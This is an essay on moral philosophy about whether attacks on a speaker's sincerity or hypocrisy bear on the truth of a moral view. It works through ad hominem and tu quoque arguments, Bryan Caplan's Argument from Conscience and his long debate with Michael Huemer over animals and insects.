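# Attacks on a moral opponent's sincerity, and whether they bear on the truth of the view

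## Kinds of personal challenge and the textbook verdict on them

A *personal challenge* is a reply to a moral claim that cites a fact about the person who makes it. People often reply this way in arguments about ethics, saying that the speaker does not live by the claim, does not really believe it, or has something to gain from it. Since the late nineteenth century, logic textbooks have classed most such replies as *ad hominem* (Latin for "to the person") and taught students to reject them. Earlier philosophers had a higher opinion of them. Moriarty writes in *You Would Say That* that eighteenth-century writers regularly attacked sceptics and deists for being unable to live their philosophy. George Berkeley, for example, mocked a freethinker who had written a book about people dying cheerfully and then seemed very sorry to be ill. Personal challenges still have defenders, including the economist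 Bryan Caplan, who has built an argument on one in a dispute with the philosopher Michael Huemer.

Anna tells her colleague Ben at lunch that buying meat from factory farms is wrong, because the animals suffer a great deal so that people can have a slightly nicer meal. Ben could dispute that by saying that chickens feel less than she supposes, or that one shopper makes no difference. Suppose he says something about Anna instead.

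"You had the chicken on Friday" is a reply about conduct. Logicians call this kind of reply the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". "Oh, come on, you don't really think that" is a *sincerity challenge*, in which Ben denies that Anna believes the view she has just put forward. "You only say that because your boyfriend is a vegan" is about motive. It doesn't question her sincerity, since people who express an opinion that suits them usually do believe it.

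These accusations are different, though Ben may well make them all together, and Friday's chicken may be his only evidence. Anna could eat chicken every week and still believe what she says about eating meat, or she could avoid meat entirely and only be pretending to believe it for the boyfriend's sake.

Textbook authors classify personal challenges differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the usual list: an *abusive* form, which cites some fault in the speaker; a *circumstantial* form, which cites self-interest; and the tu quoque. The list has no separate category for challenges to sincerity. The meaning of "circumstantial" also varies, since Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, applies the term to attacks on people who do not practise what they preach.

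### When word and deed come apart

If Anna did have the chicken, Ben will probably call her a hypocrite, but he may be wrong. Szabados and Soifer (1999), in *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will*, observe that all three typically involve a gap between word and deed, but that they do not seem morally equivalent and the boundaries between them are fuzzy.

A hypocrite regularly breaks a standard while presenting herself as someone who keeps it, so a single lapse is not enough. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, imagines a woman who says that eating meat is wrong but once ate a plate of delicious ribs at a barbecue. She can admit that she gave in to temptation and still think that eating them was wrong. This is *weakness of will*, acting against what one sincerely judges one ought to do. If she regularly ate ribs for lunch, Aikin would count her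 as insincere. He sets no fixed number of lapses and thinks the threshold depends on the vice.

A change of mind can look like insincerity from outside. Another of Aikin's characters tells an atheist that he cannot mean what he says because he used to be an altar boy. But that may have been thirty years ago, and if he grew up in a religious household, the decision may never have been his. The suspicion is harder to dismiss with politicians. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, holds that genuinely changing one's mind is not hypocritical, but grants that there are reasons to suspect leaders of pandering when they announce a change.

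Sometimes the speaker is an honest exception, because the principle never covered their own case. A father in Aikin's paper sends his child to bed at 7:30 because everyone needs a good night's sleep, and the child protests that he stays up much later himself. Adults need less sleep than small children, so he is not applying a double standard. The child could not have known this, and the protest at least gets the father to explain himself. Anna may have a similar explanation that Ben, watching her eat, does not know. She objected to factory farms, and Friday's chicken may have come from her neighbour's garden. *Hypocrisy* (2013) adds that people also forget what they have endorsed, or find that one value conflicts with another.

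### Two meanings of *ad hominem*

For most of its history, the phrase *argumentum ad hominem* referred to arguing from an opponent's own commitments and had nothing to do with insults. John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1689, explained it as pressing an opponent "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", and remarked that the name was already known. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (Hitchcock, 2006) traces the idea to Aristotle, who distinguished proof without qualification from proof relative to a particular person. Galileo used the phrase for arguments from premises that his opponent accepted but he did not.

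Ben could argue with Anna this way. Last week she told him there was nothing wrong with leather shoes, so he asks her what is wrong with a chicken sandwich. He has not attacked her. She can give up her view of meat, take back what she said about shoes, or find a difference between the two. Moriarty gives an example from mathematics. In the early twentieth century, Ernst Zermelo defended his axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, against French critics by pointing to places in their own research where they had assumed some equivalent of it.

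Locke thought the method was a poor way to reach the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he grouped it with appeals to eminent names and demands that the other side produce a better proof, all of which people use to win assent or silence objections. In his view, only proofs from "the foundations of knowledge and probability" advance anyone's knowledge. His view is understandable, because if Anna's opinions about shoes and sandwiches conflict, she has to give one up, but the conflict doesn't settle which. It also doesn't bind anyone who never conceded anything about shoes.

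The modern sense grew out of this one in the nineteenth century, according to Hitchcock. In a logic book of 1826, Richard Whately counted a person's conduct among their concessions. His example was a sportsman who is called barbarous for killing hares and trout for amusement, and who answers by asking his critics why they eat animals. Whately thought the answer fair because it obliges the critics to explain the difference. Augustus De Morgan thought the difference obvious, since the parallel would need a meat-eater "who turns butcher for amusement". Whately saw a fallacy only when someone presented such an answer as proof for everybody. By 1882 W. S. Jevons was defining the argumentum ad hominem as one that rests on the character or position of the people involved instead of the merits of the case, and he classed it as inherently irrelevant. He illustrated it with a solicitor's note to a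 barrister, "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney." Today an ad hominem means an argument against a claim from facts about its speaker, unless a writer specifies Locke's sense.

### The textbook schema

Aikin sets out the textbook version of the tu quoque in three lines, which come to this:

1. A advocates a plan because of some proposition *p*.
2. A does not follow the plan.
3. So *p* is false.

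His stock example is a father who smokes but tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. Both premises are true of him. The conclusion would be that smoking is neither unhealthy nor addictive, or at least not both. That plainly does not follow, because the father's conduct has no bearing on what tobacco does to lungs.

Suppose the smoking father and a lifelong abstainer both say that smoking is addictive. If the schema were valid, the father's habit would make the claim false when he asserted it, while the same claim could still be true when the abstainer asserted it. But they have made the same claim, and the truth of a claim does not depend on who asserts it unless it is about the speaker ("I never smoke"). Aikin (2025) argues in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that, for ad hominem arguments in general, a person's character does not alter the truth of what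 they assert, and a terrible person can have excellent reasons for asserting it.

The same is true of moral propositions. If the suffering of chickens is a strong reason not to buy them, it was also a strong reason on Friday when Anna was eating.

### Is it a fallacy at all?

Nobody in this literature defends the schema as a proof. Writers disagree about whether people really argue that way, and about what to call it when people do something milder.

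Hitchcock argues that there is no ad hominem fallacy. He uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs with some frequency and characteristically deceives. An ad hominem argument in Locke's sense is not a mistake. Hitchcock also examines real examples of the modern kinds and finds that hardly any contain the inference textbook authors complain of. A Newfoundlander writes that critics of the seal hunt do not get so emotional over pork chops, though pigs die less humanely than seals. He is explaining his animosity towards the critics, not inferring that the hunt should go on. A fur industry official lists Brigitte Bardot's convictions for inciting hatred. According to press reports, Bardot had offered no arguments against the hunt, only an appeal that drew attention because of her fame, so Hitchcock thinks it was legitimate to attack her standing.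 When the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau was corrected on whether a plane could cross the Atlantic, he joked that his critic might breathe into the fuel tank. He was changing the subject, which may be reprehensible but is not a mistake in reasoning, because he was not reasoning at all.

Hitchcock finds one author, Adam Smith, who reasons openly from the person to the work. Smith told his students that Lord Shaftesbury's sickly constitution made abstract thought too tiring for him. Hitchcock treats this as an ordinary weak argument that dubiously infers a feeble mind from a feeble body, and he cites Stephen Hawking as a counterexample.

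This is a useful corrective to the textbooks, though it relies on charitable readings of a handful of cases. In one, a climate researcher showed a slide at a 2005 talk claiming that almost all criticism of climate predictions had backing from people with much to lose. Asked what the audience should conclude, the researcher replied that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock suggested a gentler reading in a later e-mail, that listeners should scrutinise such criticism with care, and the researcher gladly accepted it, but the audience at the talk did not have that e-mail. They could still have made the bad inference without the speaker stating it, because, according to Aikin's later paper, we judge speakers automatically and the result feels like a judgement about the matter under discussion.

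Walton judges case by case whether a personal attack is a fallacy. He discusses a child who answers a parent's warning about cigarettes with "You smoke yourself". The child commits a fallacy if he rejects the argument as worthless. If he only doubts that the parent means it, the doubt is reasonable, and the parent may be able to answer it by saying that she has tried hard to stop and that nicotine is addictive. For each kind of personal attack, Walton therefore asks whether the inconsistency is real, whether the speaker can explain it, whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attacker concludes merely that this credibility is open to question or that the claim is false. In another work, *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012), he calls personal attack inherently dangerous in argument, though sometimes legitimate.

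Hitchcock and Walton therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Walton is willing to call a type of move a fallacy even if it is sometimes legitimate, and Hitchcock is not. Both think it is a mistake to conclude that a view is false just because the speaker does not live by it, but both allow that her failure to live by it can be a good reason to trust her less. How much that loss of trust matters depends on whether anyone was relying on her.

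### Testimony and argument

Sometimes people have only a speaker's word to rely on. In 1992 the Korean preacher Lee Jang-rim persuaded his followers that the world would begin to end that October, and many of them quit their jobs and sold their homes. He turned out to hold $800,000 in bonds that would not mature until 1995. In *Take My Advice—I Am Not Following It*, Mizrahi (2010) argues that followers who ignored his advice because of the bonds would have committed no fallacy. They had believed the prediction on his word, and the bonds were an excellent reason to stop trusting it.

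In *testimony*, the hearer's reason for accepting a claim is that a particular person asserts it. Aikin says the hearer needs that person to be competent, sincere and fair. Evidence that any of these qualities is missing weakens the support that the person's word provides, which is why a lawyer may properly cross-examine a witness about past lies. Such evidence does not normally show that the testimony is false. Showing that would require something like the premise Mizrahi quotes from the logician Merrilee Salmon, that most of what this person says on the subject is false. Salmon accepts this premise for scientific cranks and witnesses who have lied under oath, but thinks it is hardly ever true of anyone else.

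Anna, however, did not ask Ben to take her word for it. She gave him an argument, which he can examine without relying on her: whether the animals suffer, whether the pleasure of a meal could justify that suffering, and whether buying the meat makes him a party to it. Aikin calls arguments "speaker-neutral" because once the speaker has shared her reasons, they belong to the hearer as well. Neither an insult to the speaker nor her professorship affects whether a syllogism is valid. Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* includes the view that how ethicists live matters as little to their conclusions as how research chemists live matters to theirs. The same holds in Mizrahi's own example, in which a renowned moral philosopher who tells people not to torture animals turns out to arrange dog fights. Anyone whose only reason was her word has lost that reason, but any other reasons against torturing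 animals are unaffected.

The contrast has exceptions. Ben may depend on Anna for the facts about farms, and Aikin points out that an arguer can leave out awkward evidence or hide a gap in a long chain of steps. In these cases the hearer has to trust the speaker, so her honesty matters. But Ben can look up the facts about farms, and he can examine most of the specifically moral part of Anna's argument for himself.

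Ben therefore needs a longer argument, one that treats Anna as evidence, if he wants Friday's chicken to count against the claim itself and not just against her word. She knows the arguments and by all accounts tries to do right, yet she ate the chicken, so he infers that she does not believe what she says. He then infers that the claim is probably false, because even she does not believe it. Caplan's case against Huemer makes the same two inferences.

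## The Argument from Conscience and Huemer's reply

Caplan first made these two inferences about utilitarians, who hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most total happiness. He published the argument on the economics website Econlib in July 2014, beginning with a cruder version, the *Argument from Hypocrisy*. Utilitarianism implies that people should give all their surplus wealth to the needy, or at least to needy people, such as children, whose behaviour the gifts would hardly change. Caplan said that no utilitarian comes close, and that even the philosopher Peter Singer "only" gave 20 per cent. He asked why anyone else should take utilitarianism seriously if explicit utilitarians don't.

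He said this was closely related to the *demandingness objection*, which holds that a moral principle is false because it requires too much of people. But the demandingness objection would be just as strong if every utilitarian gave away everything, while Caplan's argument depends on utilitarians failing to live up to their principle.

Caplan saw the obvious reply that utilitarians can believe in utilitarianism but lack the willpower to live by it. He found this reply in Saint Paul, who wrote that he failed to do the good he wanted to do.

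In the *Argument from Conscience*, Caplan tries to avoid this reply by choosing people who can't plausibly give it. His example was Bill Dickens, whom he had known for almost 25 years and had never seen treat anyone badly. Dickens often did unpleasant things out of a sense of duty. He was also a utilitarian, or nearly one, and he gave generously to charity, but he still skied in Colorado and went to GenCon, a games convention. Caplan wouldn't believe Dickens if he pleaded weakness, because he thought a man like that would skip GenCon and give the money to the poor if he really thought he owed it to them. Caplan concluded that utilitarianism must seem "almost as crazy to him as it does to me".

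Caplan's other example is better than the skiing one. If Dickens forgot to tip a waiter, he would try to make it up to the waiter rather than send the tip to Oxfam. Weakness might explain why he keeps money for himself, but here he gives it up in both cases. One reader, Daniel, argued that Dickens feels guiltier about breaking a promise than about neglecting an efficient charity, so his conscience isn't even pushing him towards utilitarianism.

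Daniel was commenting on a reply by the economist Scott Sumner, also on Econlib. Sumner said he would think even more highly of Dickens if he gave away 90 per cent of his wealth, and wrote, "The doctrine is fine; it's people who come up short." This is Saint Paul's reply again, which Caplan had chosen Dickens to rule out. Sumner admitted that he didn't quite understand the revised argument. Thomas Colthurst made a better objection in a comment on the original post. He said that Dickens is exemplary by conventional standards, but the argument needs someone exemplary by utilitarian ones.

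### The two premises

Caplan gave the argument a general form in October 2016, in *Bugs*, a post on Bet On It, the newsletter that now carries his older posts. It has two premises:

1. If even the morally scrupulous advocates of a view X do not live in accordance with it, the best explanation is that they do not really believe X.
2. If even the dedicated advocates of X do not really believe it, then X is probably false.

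This report calls the first the *belief premise* and the second the *truth premise*. Caplan argues from conduct to a claim about belief, and from that claim to his conclusion, and he hedges both steps. Huemer therefore cannot end the discussion by pointing out that this is a tu quoque, as a reader using the name Pajser thought he could.

The wording shifts from "morally scrupulous" advocates in the belief premise to "dedicated" ones in the truth premise. These need not be the same people, since someone can campaign tirelessly for a cause and be quite lax in private. In that case, Saint Paul's reply can be made again.

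### The argument from insects

*Bugs* was about animal rights. People kill insects whenever they walk, and they pay others to kill more when they buy or rent a house. Caplan had never heard even a strict vegan condemn any of this. The belief premise then implies that vegans don't really think killing insects is wrong, and the truth premise implies that it probably isn't. Caplan asked why mice and rats, or cows and pigs, should count if insects don't.

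Caplan looked at what activists had written about killing insects. The campaign group PETA holds that all animals have a right to live free from unnecessary suffering, but it tells people to judge case by case when they may kill insects. Caplan thought nobody would talk about human beings this way. A driver who killed hundreds of people while crossing the country could not excuse himself by saying that he had to make the trip. An online Animal Rights FAQ says that insects can probably suffer, if only in a primitive way, and recommends giving them the benefit of the doubt. Caplan replied that even its author doesn't refrain from killing insects, so there is probably no real possibility that killing them is very wrong.

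That is a lot to conclude from one man's habits, and Caplan offered no evidence of what those habits were. He also said he had searched for academic work on the question and found none. A reader of the newsletter pointed him to Brian Tomasik, who has compared the cost-effectiveness of different ways to reduce insect suffering, so at least one advocate seems to take the implication seriously.

### "Just look at the arguments"

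Huemer (2016), an ethical vegetarian, replied on Facebook within a day. He did not deny that vegans kill insects. He said that the best way to find out whether a claim is true is to look at the arguments for and against it, especially when they are simple and easy to find, as he thought they were here. He argued that it seems wrong to cause extreme suffering for minor benefits to oneself, and that anyone who looks at what happens on factory farms will be horrified. He asked how the number of insects people kill could be evidence that pain isn't bad. If Caplan thought it self-evident that pain matters only in intelligent creatures, people could check that by introspection, without studying the behaviour of PETA's members. Huemer had tried this and found the idea not even plausible.

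Huemer added a counterexample. By Caplan's test, defenders of slavery who knew Thomas Jefferson could have decided that slavery was probably right, since even Jefferson held slaves. This shows that the argument goes wrong somewhere, but not which premise is at fault. Another of Huemer's remarks, which a reader called Maurizio passed on, challenges the belief premise. Huemer said that most people would rather fit in than do right, so they go along with convention even when they think it is wrong. If so, their behaviour is a poor guide to their moral beliefs.

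Caplan answered the following week in his *Reply to Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (including Bugs)*. He agreed that one should normally examine the arguments directly rather than look at their advocates. He claimed only that the Argument from Conscience provides some additional insight, which is occasionally enough to break an impasse. He denied that Jefferson's slaveholding made slavery "probably right", but accepted that it "at least slightly undermined the credibility of the case against slavery", and that this effect would be stronger the more scrupulous Jefferson otherwise seemed.

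This is consistent, but it weakens the argument. The truth premise ends with "probably false", whereas in Jefferson's case Caplan settled for a slight loss of credibility. He treated an advocate's conduct as one piece of evidence to weigh against the rest, when he could have said that Jefferson wasn't scrupulous enough to qualify, or that one slaveholder can't stand for all the opponents of slavery. Vegans' conduct towards insects then has to be weighed in the same way, and Caplan gave no reason to think that it outweighs the direct case against factory farms.

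Caplan also applied the argument to Huemer. He argued that Huemer painfully kills a lot of insects by living in a house and driving a car, but is "a wonderful person" who wouldn't do this if he really believed it wrong to cause pain for minor benefits. Caplan inferred that Huemer, too, finds it obvious that the pain of very stupid creatures hardly matters.

But Huemer might think that insects feel nothing, in which case he would break no principle by driving, and the belief premise would not apply to him. Caplan thought that insects probably do feel pain. He also asked whether, if they do, it would really be wrong to build a house when one could live in a tent. This is a good question, but it is an ordinary counterexample to Huemer's principle and has no bearing on his sincerity, since a vegan who lived in a tent would have to answer it too.

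### From insects to farm animals

In a guest post, *Huemer Replies on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Huemer complained that Caplan had spent most of his time on the wrong step. Even if animal advocates really don't think killing insects is wrong, and they are right, nothing follows about cows unless factory farming is wrong only if killing insects is wrong. Huemer thought that claim clearly false. Farm animals are more intelligent than insects, and he thought they probably suffer more. Giving up factory farming would also be much easier than giving up killing insects, which would mean abandoning civilisation.

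Caplan granted on 14 October that the conclusion about farming did not follow logically from the one about insects, and that farm animals are more intelligent than insects, but he disputed the rest. By one estimate American cars kill over 30 trillion insects a year, so he thought it very likely that insects suffer more in total than domesticated animals do. He added that people could kill fewer insects without ending civilisation, and that he would much rather drive 10 per cent less than stop eating animal products. He said he wanted the insect example to extract two concessions: that causing immense pain for minor gain is sometimes acceptable, and that the victims' low intelligence is one key reason why. The burden of proof would then be back on the critics of farming, he argued.

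Neither premise of the Argument from Conscience covers this step. It depends on how much intelligence affects the badness of pain, and most of the rest of the 2016 debate was about that. Huemer thought the number of animals was large enough to outweigh any reasonable discount for their lower intelligence. If people slaughter about 50 billion land animals a year, and their suffering counts for only a thousandth as much as ours, factory farming is still as bad as having 50 million people tortured in camps. Caplan replied that a thousandth was far too generous. If cows gave people no enjoyment, he would sacrifice a million of them to save one creature of normal human intelligence.

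Huemer then drew Caplan's view as a graph of how bad pain is at each level of intelligence. The line is almost flat from insects to cows, rises about a millionfold somewhere between cows and people, and then flattens again, so that a genius's pain is no worse than other people's. Huemer called the theory ad hoc. Caplan said the graph described his view accurately.

Caplan raised sincerity again in his last post of that year, *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*. Huemer had said it was far from obvious that people may kill insects indiscriminately if insects feel pain. Caplan replied that whether insects feel pain is then a vital question, yet animal advocates put little time into investigating it. He inferred that they "probably tacitly agree" with him. This is better evidence than the driving, because reading up on insect biology is much easier than giving up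 a car, so weakness is less of an excuse.

In the same post, though, Caplan largely cleared Huemer of the charge over farm animals. He wrote that if Huemer convinced him, he would live as Huemer does, and would even give up ice cream if he couldn't find a cruelty-free kind. He could not understand people who agree with Huemer and go on eating meat. His one remaining complaint about Huemer was that a man with such beliefs ought to devote his intellectual career to animals and spend thousands of hours on biology journals. Huemer later published a book on the subject, *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, and Caplan added a footnote to say so.

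### Jefferson Caplan and Statist Caplan

The two men returned to the subject in 2021, when Caplan ran an online book club on *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer's introduction to philosophy. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 5*, Caplan said he felt obliged to go on because at least two people he knew had told him that Huemer had changed their minds about animals, and nobody had ever told Caplan that he had changed theirs.

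This time Caplan pointed to Huemer's book, which describes meat-eaters as "horrible" and advises vegetarians to insist on vegetarian restaurants when they eat with them. Caplan thought this was a tremendous underreaction, because if meat-eaters are even half as bad as Huemer says, he shouldn't be socialising with them at all. Caplan's explanation was that vegetarians "on some level" sense that their premises are shakier than they admit. This is a weaker charge than the one in *Bugs*, that advocates do not believe their view, because it allows that they may believe it but have doubts.

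Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value: Huemer's Response* with two invented dialogues. In one, Thomas Jefferson tells a character called Jefferson Caplan that slavery is an abomination. Jefferson Caplan retorts that Jefferson owns slaves and spends his time with other slave masters, like George Washington, so he must know deep down that slavery is fine. Huemer didn't know how Jefferson would answer, but he was sure that the retort didn't help either man get at the truth. It might shame Jefferson into endorsing slavery, but it would give him no significant evidence that slavery is right.

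Huemer then has the pair discuss slavery itself. Jefferson Caplan says white people are smarter. When asked why that should entitle them to oppress anyone, he says it is a brute fact and needs no explanation. He adds that he beat one of his slaves that day and it seemed fine to him. This half of the dialogue parodies Caplan's claim about intelligence and pain, and would work equally well if nobody had mentioned Jefferson's slaves.

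The other dialogue is about Caplan's own politics. He and Huemer both reject the authority of government, and Regular Caplan calls taxation theft and war mass murder. Statist Caplan replies that Regular Caplan is friendly with some government employees and doesn't react to veterans as he would to mass murderers, so he must know deep down that government is fine. A reader, Bravin Neff, had made a similar joke in 2016 about anarcho-capitalists who teach at public universities, as Caplan does.

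This is harder for Caplan to answer than the Jefferson case, because he can't dismiss it as something that slightly weakens somebody else's credibility. By the belief premise, his own friendships are evidence that he isn't an anarchist. He could say that anarchism doesn't require anyone to shun civil servants, but then a vegan can say the same about having dinner with meat-eaters.

Huemer conceded that Caplan had noticed a real pattern. When a society has had a horrible practice, he wrote, some critics of the practice have almost always failed to dissociate themselves fully from it. He didn't know why, but he thought that discussing this would not help anyone understand their obligations, and that impugning someone's sincerity, or otherwise debating their psychology, "virtually never" helps.

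Caplan published his rejoinder in early October 2021. He said that almost nothing resolves deep philosophical disagreements, so perhaps psychology does no worse than the alternatives. He reminded Huemer that a chapter on psychology is one of the best parts of Huemer's own book on political authority. He granted that attacks on sincerity "seem more futile", but asked whether a "direct appeal to sincerity", like the Argument from Conscience, might do better.

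An appeal and an attack both depend on the belief premise. Asking someone to consider whether he believes what he is saying is more polite than telling him that he doesn't, but the better tone does not support the premise.

Caplan found the Jefferson dialogue unpersuasive and did not address Statist Caplan. He gave up on changing Huemer's mind and tried to explain how things looked to him. Huemer, he suggested, would think it obtuse for a believer in plant rights to call caring about pain arbitrary. To Caplan, and he thought to virtually every non-vegan, the moral gap between humans and animals seems almost as vast as the gap between animals and plants seems to Huemer.

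### What would it mean for Dickens not to believe it?

Huemer finally discussed Bill Dickens that year in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club: Huemer's Last Word*. Huemer is not a utilitarian, so he was not defending his own theory. He argued that most people have strong emotional motives apart from their ethical beliefs, and that these emotions produce most seemingly ethical behaviour and are powerfully affected by social norms. Dickens is naturally cooperative and respectful, so he would look conscientious by conventional standards whatever he thought about ethical theory. Huemer did expect Dickens's utilitarianism to make some difference, and guessed that he gives more to charity than most non-utilitarians do.

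This explanation competes with Caplan's "best explanation", so it counts against the belief premise. It also accounts for the waiter case, which Saint Paul's reply did not. If a decent man with ordinary feelings became convinced of utilitarianism, we would expect him to still feel guilty about forgetting a tip.

Huemer then asked what the alternative was. Dickens might have been lying and kept up a weird hoax for 25 years, or he might only have thought he believed in utilitarianism. But when Dickens considers the arguments for utilitarianism, they either seem right to him or they don't. If they do, it is bizarre that they persuade him that he believes the theory without persuading him of the theory itself. If they don't, it is odd that he affirms them.

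The last possibility Huemer considered was that Dickens consciously believes in utilitarianism but unconsciously believes in deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. Even then, Huemer thought, the conscious belief is more likely to be correct in most such conflicts. This is an objection to the truth premise, and it also applies to vegetarians who doubt their view "on some level". Caplan could answer that unconscious reactions are moral intuitions, which both men use to test theories. But then the intuition would be the evidence against utilitarianism, and Caplan could appeal to it directly without any facts about Dickens's holidays.

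Huemer also suggested that the insect examples never worked on vegans because Caplan couldn't believe that anyone really cares about other species. "Some people do in fact care," Huemer wrote. He compared Caplan to a Trump supporter who can't believe that Caplan cares about foreigners, and who tries to prove that he doesn't by saying that he surely approves of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Someone who cared about foreigners, and who thought the bombing comparable to immigration restrictions, would oppose the bombing too.

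### The exchange of 2025

In 2025 Matthew Adelstein, who writes the newsletter Bentham's Bulldog, interviewed Huemer about insects, and Caplan joined in again. In his introduction, *Ethics and Insecticide*, Caplan called Huemer an ethical vegetarian who "practices what he preaches", and said that he himself had probably never failed so badly at persuasion.

Caplan also redescribed his 2016 argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which rejects a view because something absurd follows from it. He argued that if animal suffering matters, so does insect suffering, and then driving a car is monstrous. In *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1* he conceded that both of Huemer's moral premises initially seem plausible, but rejected them because of what they imply. He did not withdraw the Argument from Conscience, but neither post relies on it or mentions what vegetarians secretly believe.

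Huemer had also made a concession. His book says that insects almost certainly don't feel pain. In *Ethics and Insecticide: The Transcript*, he said he hoped they were not sentient but couldn't claim to know it. So he could no longer be sure that his driving was harmless. He still didn't think this counted against his principle. If people turned out to be torturing others every time they scratched their ears, he said, scratching one's ear would be terrible.

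Huemer also speculated a little about psychology, which he had told Caplan not to do. He suggested that when people realise they have been doing something all along, they start to feel that it can't be so bad. He admitted that this "wasn't his [Caplan's] argument", but thought it was what was going on psychologically.

Adelstein is an awkward case for the belief premise. He thinks insects are probably conscious, there are so many of them that their suffering is the most important problem in the world, and most of them have bad lives. He therefore thinks the world is better with fewer insects, and that driving to the store, which kills some, is "perhaps even praiseworthy". In *Bugs*, Caplan took everyday killing of this sort as a sign that people don't care about insects, but Adelstein can do it because he cares about them. Caplan called Adelstein dogmatic and said they were at an impasse,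 but did not accuse him of insincerity.

Adelstein (2025), in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, asked readers to imagine scientists discovering that every square inch of wall is in agony. Living in houses would be dreadful, and people's sense that houses are obviously harmless would be no objection, because they formed it before they knew about the walls. He meant this as a reply to the reductio, but it also bears on sincerity. A vegan who drives to work has probably never thought much about insects, and a habit she formed without considering a question is weak evidence of how she would answer it. Caplan himself observes that animal advocates have hardly looked into insect pain, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits tacit agreement with him.

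## Does breaking a principle show that one does not believe it?

A boy whose father smokes may never conclude that tobacco is harmless. He is more likely to conclude that his father doesn't mean what he says. Aikin thinks that many charges of hypocrisy make better sense when read this way, and he sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A proposes a plan because of some proposition *p*.
2. A does not follow the plan.
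3. So A is insincere about the plan, about *p*, or about both.
4. Nobody has authority on a matter without being sincere about it.
5. So A has no authority on the plan or on *p*.

The third line is Caplan's belief premise without the restriction to scrupulous people. Aikin reaches it through a principle he calls "Actions Speak Louder than Words", under which anyone who recommends a plan but doesn't act on it either isn't committed to it or is really committed to the opposite. Nearly everybody would fail that test as stated, so he adds conditions.

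### Three conditions, and a smoker who meets them all

Breaking a principle shows that a speaker does not believe it only if the lapse is habitual. Aikin's vegetarian, who once ate a plate of ribs at a barbecue, can say that their being delicious "doesn't make it OK, it just makes it hard", and there is little reason to doubt her. The lapse must also be close in time to the claim and the speaker's own choice as an adult, so having been an altar boy thirty years ago does not count against an atheist's sincerity. Aikin notes that people express the condition about timing when they complain that someone said one thing and "then turned right around" and did another.

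Finally, the speaker's circumstances must have been similar in the ways that matter to the reasons for the plan. This condition excuses the father who stays up later than his child. The reasons against smoking, disease and addiction, apply to a father who smokes as much as to his son.

The smoking father meets all three conditions. He smokes every day, he had a cigarette this morning, and smoking is as bad for his lungs as for anyone else's. Aikin's test would count him as insincere, yet he may well believe what he tells his son. Many smokers think they ought to stop and have spent money trying to. Aikin himself ends his paper by describing the father as someone who cannot help doing what he believes is bad.

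The father may not even be a hypocrite, since a man who says "don't end up like me" is not presenting himself as someone who keeps the rule. But his son couldn't tell that from how much he smokes. The three conditions rule out some innocent explanations of a lapse, such as a single temptation or a change of mind, but addiction or weakness could still explain the cases that meet them.

The words "or both" in the third line also matter, because Anna might be certain that chickens suffer on factory farms but much less certain that she has to stop buying chicken. If so, what she eats for lunch is evidence about the second belief but hardly any evidence about the first.

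### Hare's strict view

If nobody could sincerely make a moral judgement and then act against it, breaking a principle would always show that one does not believe it. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare came close to saying that nobody can do this in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* reconstructs his argument. The function of a judgement like "I ought to do *a*" is to guide conduct, so it must answer the question "What shall I do?" Hare thought that only a command to oneself, such as "Let me do *a*", could answer that question. The judgement therefore entails the command, and anyone who assents to the judgement must also assent to the command.

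Hare then says that anyone who sincerely assents to such a command carries it out if the time has come and he is able to. So a person who sincerely thinks he ought to do something now will do it if he can. If Anna could have ordered the soup but didn't, she did not sincerely judge that she ought to.

The Ming-dynasty Confucian Wang Yangming held a similar view long before Hare. He taught that someone who knows a moral truth and does not practise it does not know it at all (quoted in Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022, *The moral behavior of ethics professors*).

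Hare knew that people often seem to break their own principles, and he offered two explanations. Sometimes the speaker uses "ought" in inverted commas, meaning only that other people require the act or that she would feel guilty about omitting it. In other cases she means it fully but is psychologically unable to comply. Hare put Saint Paul in this second group, so even he accepted that someone can believe a principle and be unable to follow it, which is the reply Caplan tried to rule out by choosing Bill Dickens. If Ben adopted Hare's theory, he would still need to know more about Anna than what she ate, because he cannot see from across the lunch table whether she was able to resist the chicken.

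The theory also implies that nobody ever freely does what she sincerely thinks, at that moment, she ought not to do, but most people can remember doing exactly that.

### Some motivation is not enough

*Motivational internalism* is the thesis that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Its more common form is much weaker than Hare's view, because it allows other motives to outweigh this motivation.

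Leibowitz's students, he writes in *Moral Deliberation and Ad Hominem Fallacies*, read Peter Singer's argument that people ought to give a good part of their income to famine relief, and they want to know whether Singer gives. He does, but Leibowitz asks what they could have inferred if he gave nothing. Singer might have a weak will, lack any motivation to do what he thinks right, or not believe his conclusion. If a philosopher could rule out the first two explanations on general grounds, only disbelief would remain. But as Leibowitz observes in a footnote, internalism implies only that people have some motivation to do what they think right, and other motivations may outweigh it. So the students could not deduce that Singer disbelieved his own argument, though they should become more confident that he did.

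That conclusion is right, but it doesn't settle how much more confident they should be. If the weaker internalism is true, we should look for cases in which the speaker seems to have no motivation at all, and these are easiest to recognise when following the principle requires no sacrifice. Suppose the canteen serves a bean chilli and a chicken chilli at the same price, and Anna can't taste the difference. If she takes the chicken as often as the beans, Ben has a decent argument that she doesn't believe her principle. Last Friday the alternative was a limp salad, and Anna is fond of chicken, so she may well have felt some reluctance that wasn't strong enough to stop her.

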